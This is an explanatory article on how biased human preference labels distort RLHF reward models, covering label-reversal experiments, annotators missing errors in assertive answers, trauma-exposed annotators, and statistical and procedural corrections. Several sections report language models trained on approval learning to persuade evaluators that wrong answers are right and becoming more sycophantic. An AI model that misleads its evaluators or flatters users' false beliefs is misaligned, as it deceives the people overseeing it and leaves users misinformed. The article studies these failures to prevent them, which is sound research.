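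Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, but reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently after the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were reversed.

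This is a harsher test than ordinary guessing. Annotators who flip a coin between two close answers will be right about half the time, but Wu reversed every close pair, which is closer to what would happen if annotators shared a bad habit for settling close calls. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the percentages describe additional errors. Gemma tolerated twice as many as DeBERTa, and the even larger reward models that companies use may tolerate more.

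### When wrong answers sound sure

An annotator who checks a chatbot's answer is more like a juror listening to a witness than like the witness. When Smalarz and Wells praised mistaken witnesses, viewers found them as believable as accurate ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found a similar problem with the tone of chatbot answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They gave five models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and asked paid annotators to mark the errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

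| Hidden instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but annotators marked the fewest in them, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The annotators' figures combine several people's judgments of each answer, so pooling did not solve the problem. The researchers' own checking was not double-blind, since they knew the hypothesis, but that would not easily explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

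Taking the majority verdict may even have hidden some errors. If each of five annotators has an independent 30% chance of spotting a mistake, a majority will spot it only 16% of the time, but at least one person will 83% of the time. However, if each person also wrongly marks 5% of sound answers, 23% of sound answers will get at least one mark. A developer could send every marked answer to an expert instead of letting the majority overrule the one person who noticed. This proposal follows from the arithmetic, and it would help less if the assertive tone misled all five people.

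Annotators in another group rated the assertive answers as better overall. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was .68, though good answers may sound more assertive because they are good. Hosking and colleagues describe only one of the five models, Llama 2, as trained with RLHF on its own fresh answers. It sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways, and all five are now old.

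### Training towards whatever wins

RLHF trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that annotators prefer. If annotators miss errors in assertive answers, training can make such answers more common whether or not they are correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this can happen with real evaluators. Models trained on a reward that stood in for human approval became better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. These models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. People accepted wrong answers more often than before training, but the increase was much smaller than after training on approval. On the questions, the explanations weren't very convincing, and evaluators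 often chose "unsure". Rewarding correctness directly is therefore safer where a program can check the answer.

Flattery is a well-studied case of the same problem. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief may please an annotator more than one that corrects it. In 2025 OpenAI blamed a flattering update to its chatbot partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. If every flattering answer scores *d* points higher than every correction, their result reduces to

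new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × *d*)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose annotators prefer the flattering answer 53% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.12, and the chatbot originally flatters users 20% of the time. With β at 10, the rate rises to 45%, and with β at 20, to 73%. A 3-point bias that would hardly matter in a survey can change the model's usual behaviour.

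To test how often real reward models favour flattery, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the flattering answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set produced more flattery on those prompts and less on the others. So optimising for approval can also make a chatbot more truthful, if the reward model scores corrections higher than flattery.

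Annotators may reward flattery because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person will tend to favour answers that confirm their own beliefs. This resembles the argument for keeping the investigating detective away from the lineup. Nobody has shown that separating the two roles reduces flattery, but a designer could test it by having both the prompt's writer and a stranger judge the answers to each prompt.

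### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators might share another bias. Some annotators read accounts of abuse, violence or suicide, for low pay and with little support. They may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort over those that also suggest practical help. Nobody has shown that psychological strain changes preference labels, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material.

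The strain could affect preference labels if a vendor moves people from labelling violent material to comparing chatbot answers, or if the conversations being compared are themselves distressing. Either way, the judgments of colleagues with the same workload could shift in the same direction. The researchers predict that the preference for comfort will grow with exposure. Testing this would require records of what each annotator had read, which companies don't publish.

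The proposed audit looks for traces in models instead. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each from every model. Software would measure, for example, how early an answer offers comfort and its ratio of comforting sentences to sentences that suggest help. The planned pilot compares three versions of an open model called Tulu 3. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's training data, so the pilot can show whether the measurements work but not whether distressed annotators caused any patterns it finds.

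A company could test the cause more directly by randomising the order in which annotators do the distressing and neutral batches already assigned to them, then comparing their choices on a fixed set of pairs after each type. Placing the same pairs early and late in a shift would test for fatigue. No published study appears to have tried either test on preference annotators. Working conditions are a system variable, unlike the lighting at a crime, and a company has good reason to improve them whatever the results.

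### Correcting labels after collection

A developer who suspects that some labels are biased can give them less influence in training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a level of trust, *t*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*t* × (r(A) − r(B)))

When *t* is near 0, the label has almost no effect on the scores. An AI judge estimates the probability that each choice reflects a known bias, and *t* falls as that probability rises. For example, people who read about a politically active woman called Linda often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method would give that choice a low *t* but keep *t* higher for annotators who got the question right.

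The researchers tested the method on a collection of 30,000 questions designed to reveal such biases. They simulated annotators who gave three biased labels for every correct one. A model trained with equal trust in every label answered 1.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for a model trained with adjusted trust. The model had scored 42.4% before this training.

These gains depended on how well the AI judge recognised each bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four types on which it did little better than chance. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct the judge where it tended to get things backwards. Real labels don't arrive sorted by type of bias, and no people took part in the study. The method also assumes there is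 a correct answer. If an AI judge classifies a liking for rhyming poems as a bias, the developer replaces the annotators' preferences with the judge's.

To counter flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.12 would cancel the lead and keep flattery at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they haven't tested that claim in practice. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect when a belief is false and when an answer agrees with it.

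Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, address the different question of whether to accept a label, ask for another review or pay for a final ruling. If reviewers normally approve 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is right by 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. But if the reviewers all prefer longer answers, they might approve 80% of the wrong labels that favour the longer answer.

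Suppose a label starts with a 70% chance of being right, and there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias toward approving it even if it is wrong. After eight approvals in ten reviews, software that treats the reviews as independent will put the label's chance of being right at 99.99%. Software that allows for the bias will settle at about 90%, however many similar reviews it collects, because biased reviewers would give a wrong label the same approvals that a right label gets. Yang and colleagues prove that treating reviews as independent can lead to certainty in a wrong label.

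Some real reviews are just as uninformative. In a set of deliberately tricky comparisons that Yang and colleagues examined, later AI judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so more reviews of that kind would waste money.

The solution to a shared bias is evidence from a source that doesn't have it. One test of this used 40 factual claims, with AI models as the reviewers. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. A background note gave the date as 22 September, and the models that read it wrongly accepted the claim. The software estimated a 76% chance that they were right, but still sent the claim to another model for a ruling. That model hadn't seen the note, searched for evidence itself, and correctly rejected the claim.

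The method made no errors on the 40 claims, while a version that ignored shared bias made one, a difference too small to mean much. A simple rule that got a second label for every claim and asked for a ruling whenever the two labels disagreed also made no errors, but it cost 44% more. The experiment therefore supports consulting an independent source more than it supports this method of deciding when to consult one.

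### Preventing shared errors

Statistical corrections need some way to recognise a bias in the finished labels, such as an AI judge, a flattery detector or an independent ruling. A change in procedure can sometimes remove a bias without anyone knowing which labels it affected. For example, if annotators choose the left-hand answer 56% of the time between two equally good answers, shuffling the sides gives each model that advantage half the time, so the shared error cancels out and each model's win rate returns to 50%.

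Recruitment can also reduce correlated errors. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's 1,000 annotators worked in 100 separate groups of ten instead of five groups of 200, they would be equivalent to about 526 independent people instead of 48, given the same correlation within groups. This assumes that separate groups make independent errors, which is unlikely if they all follow the same instructions. Smaller groups also wouldn't remove a bias that every group has.

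Shuffling answers between sides of the screen can't remove an assertive tone. A designer could instead split each answer into separate factual claims and have annotators check each claim against an independent source, without seeing the original wording. Other annotators would still judge the complete answer for clarity and usefulness. This would also address the leniency that *Averaging Bias* describes, since nine sound statements could no longer lead annotators to excuse an invented one. The proposal extends the forensic practice of withholding biasing context, but it still needs to be tested on annotators. The checks would cost more per answer, so a designer might reserve them for answers where a factual error could do serious harm.
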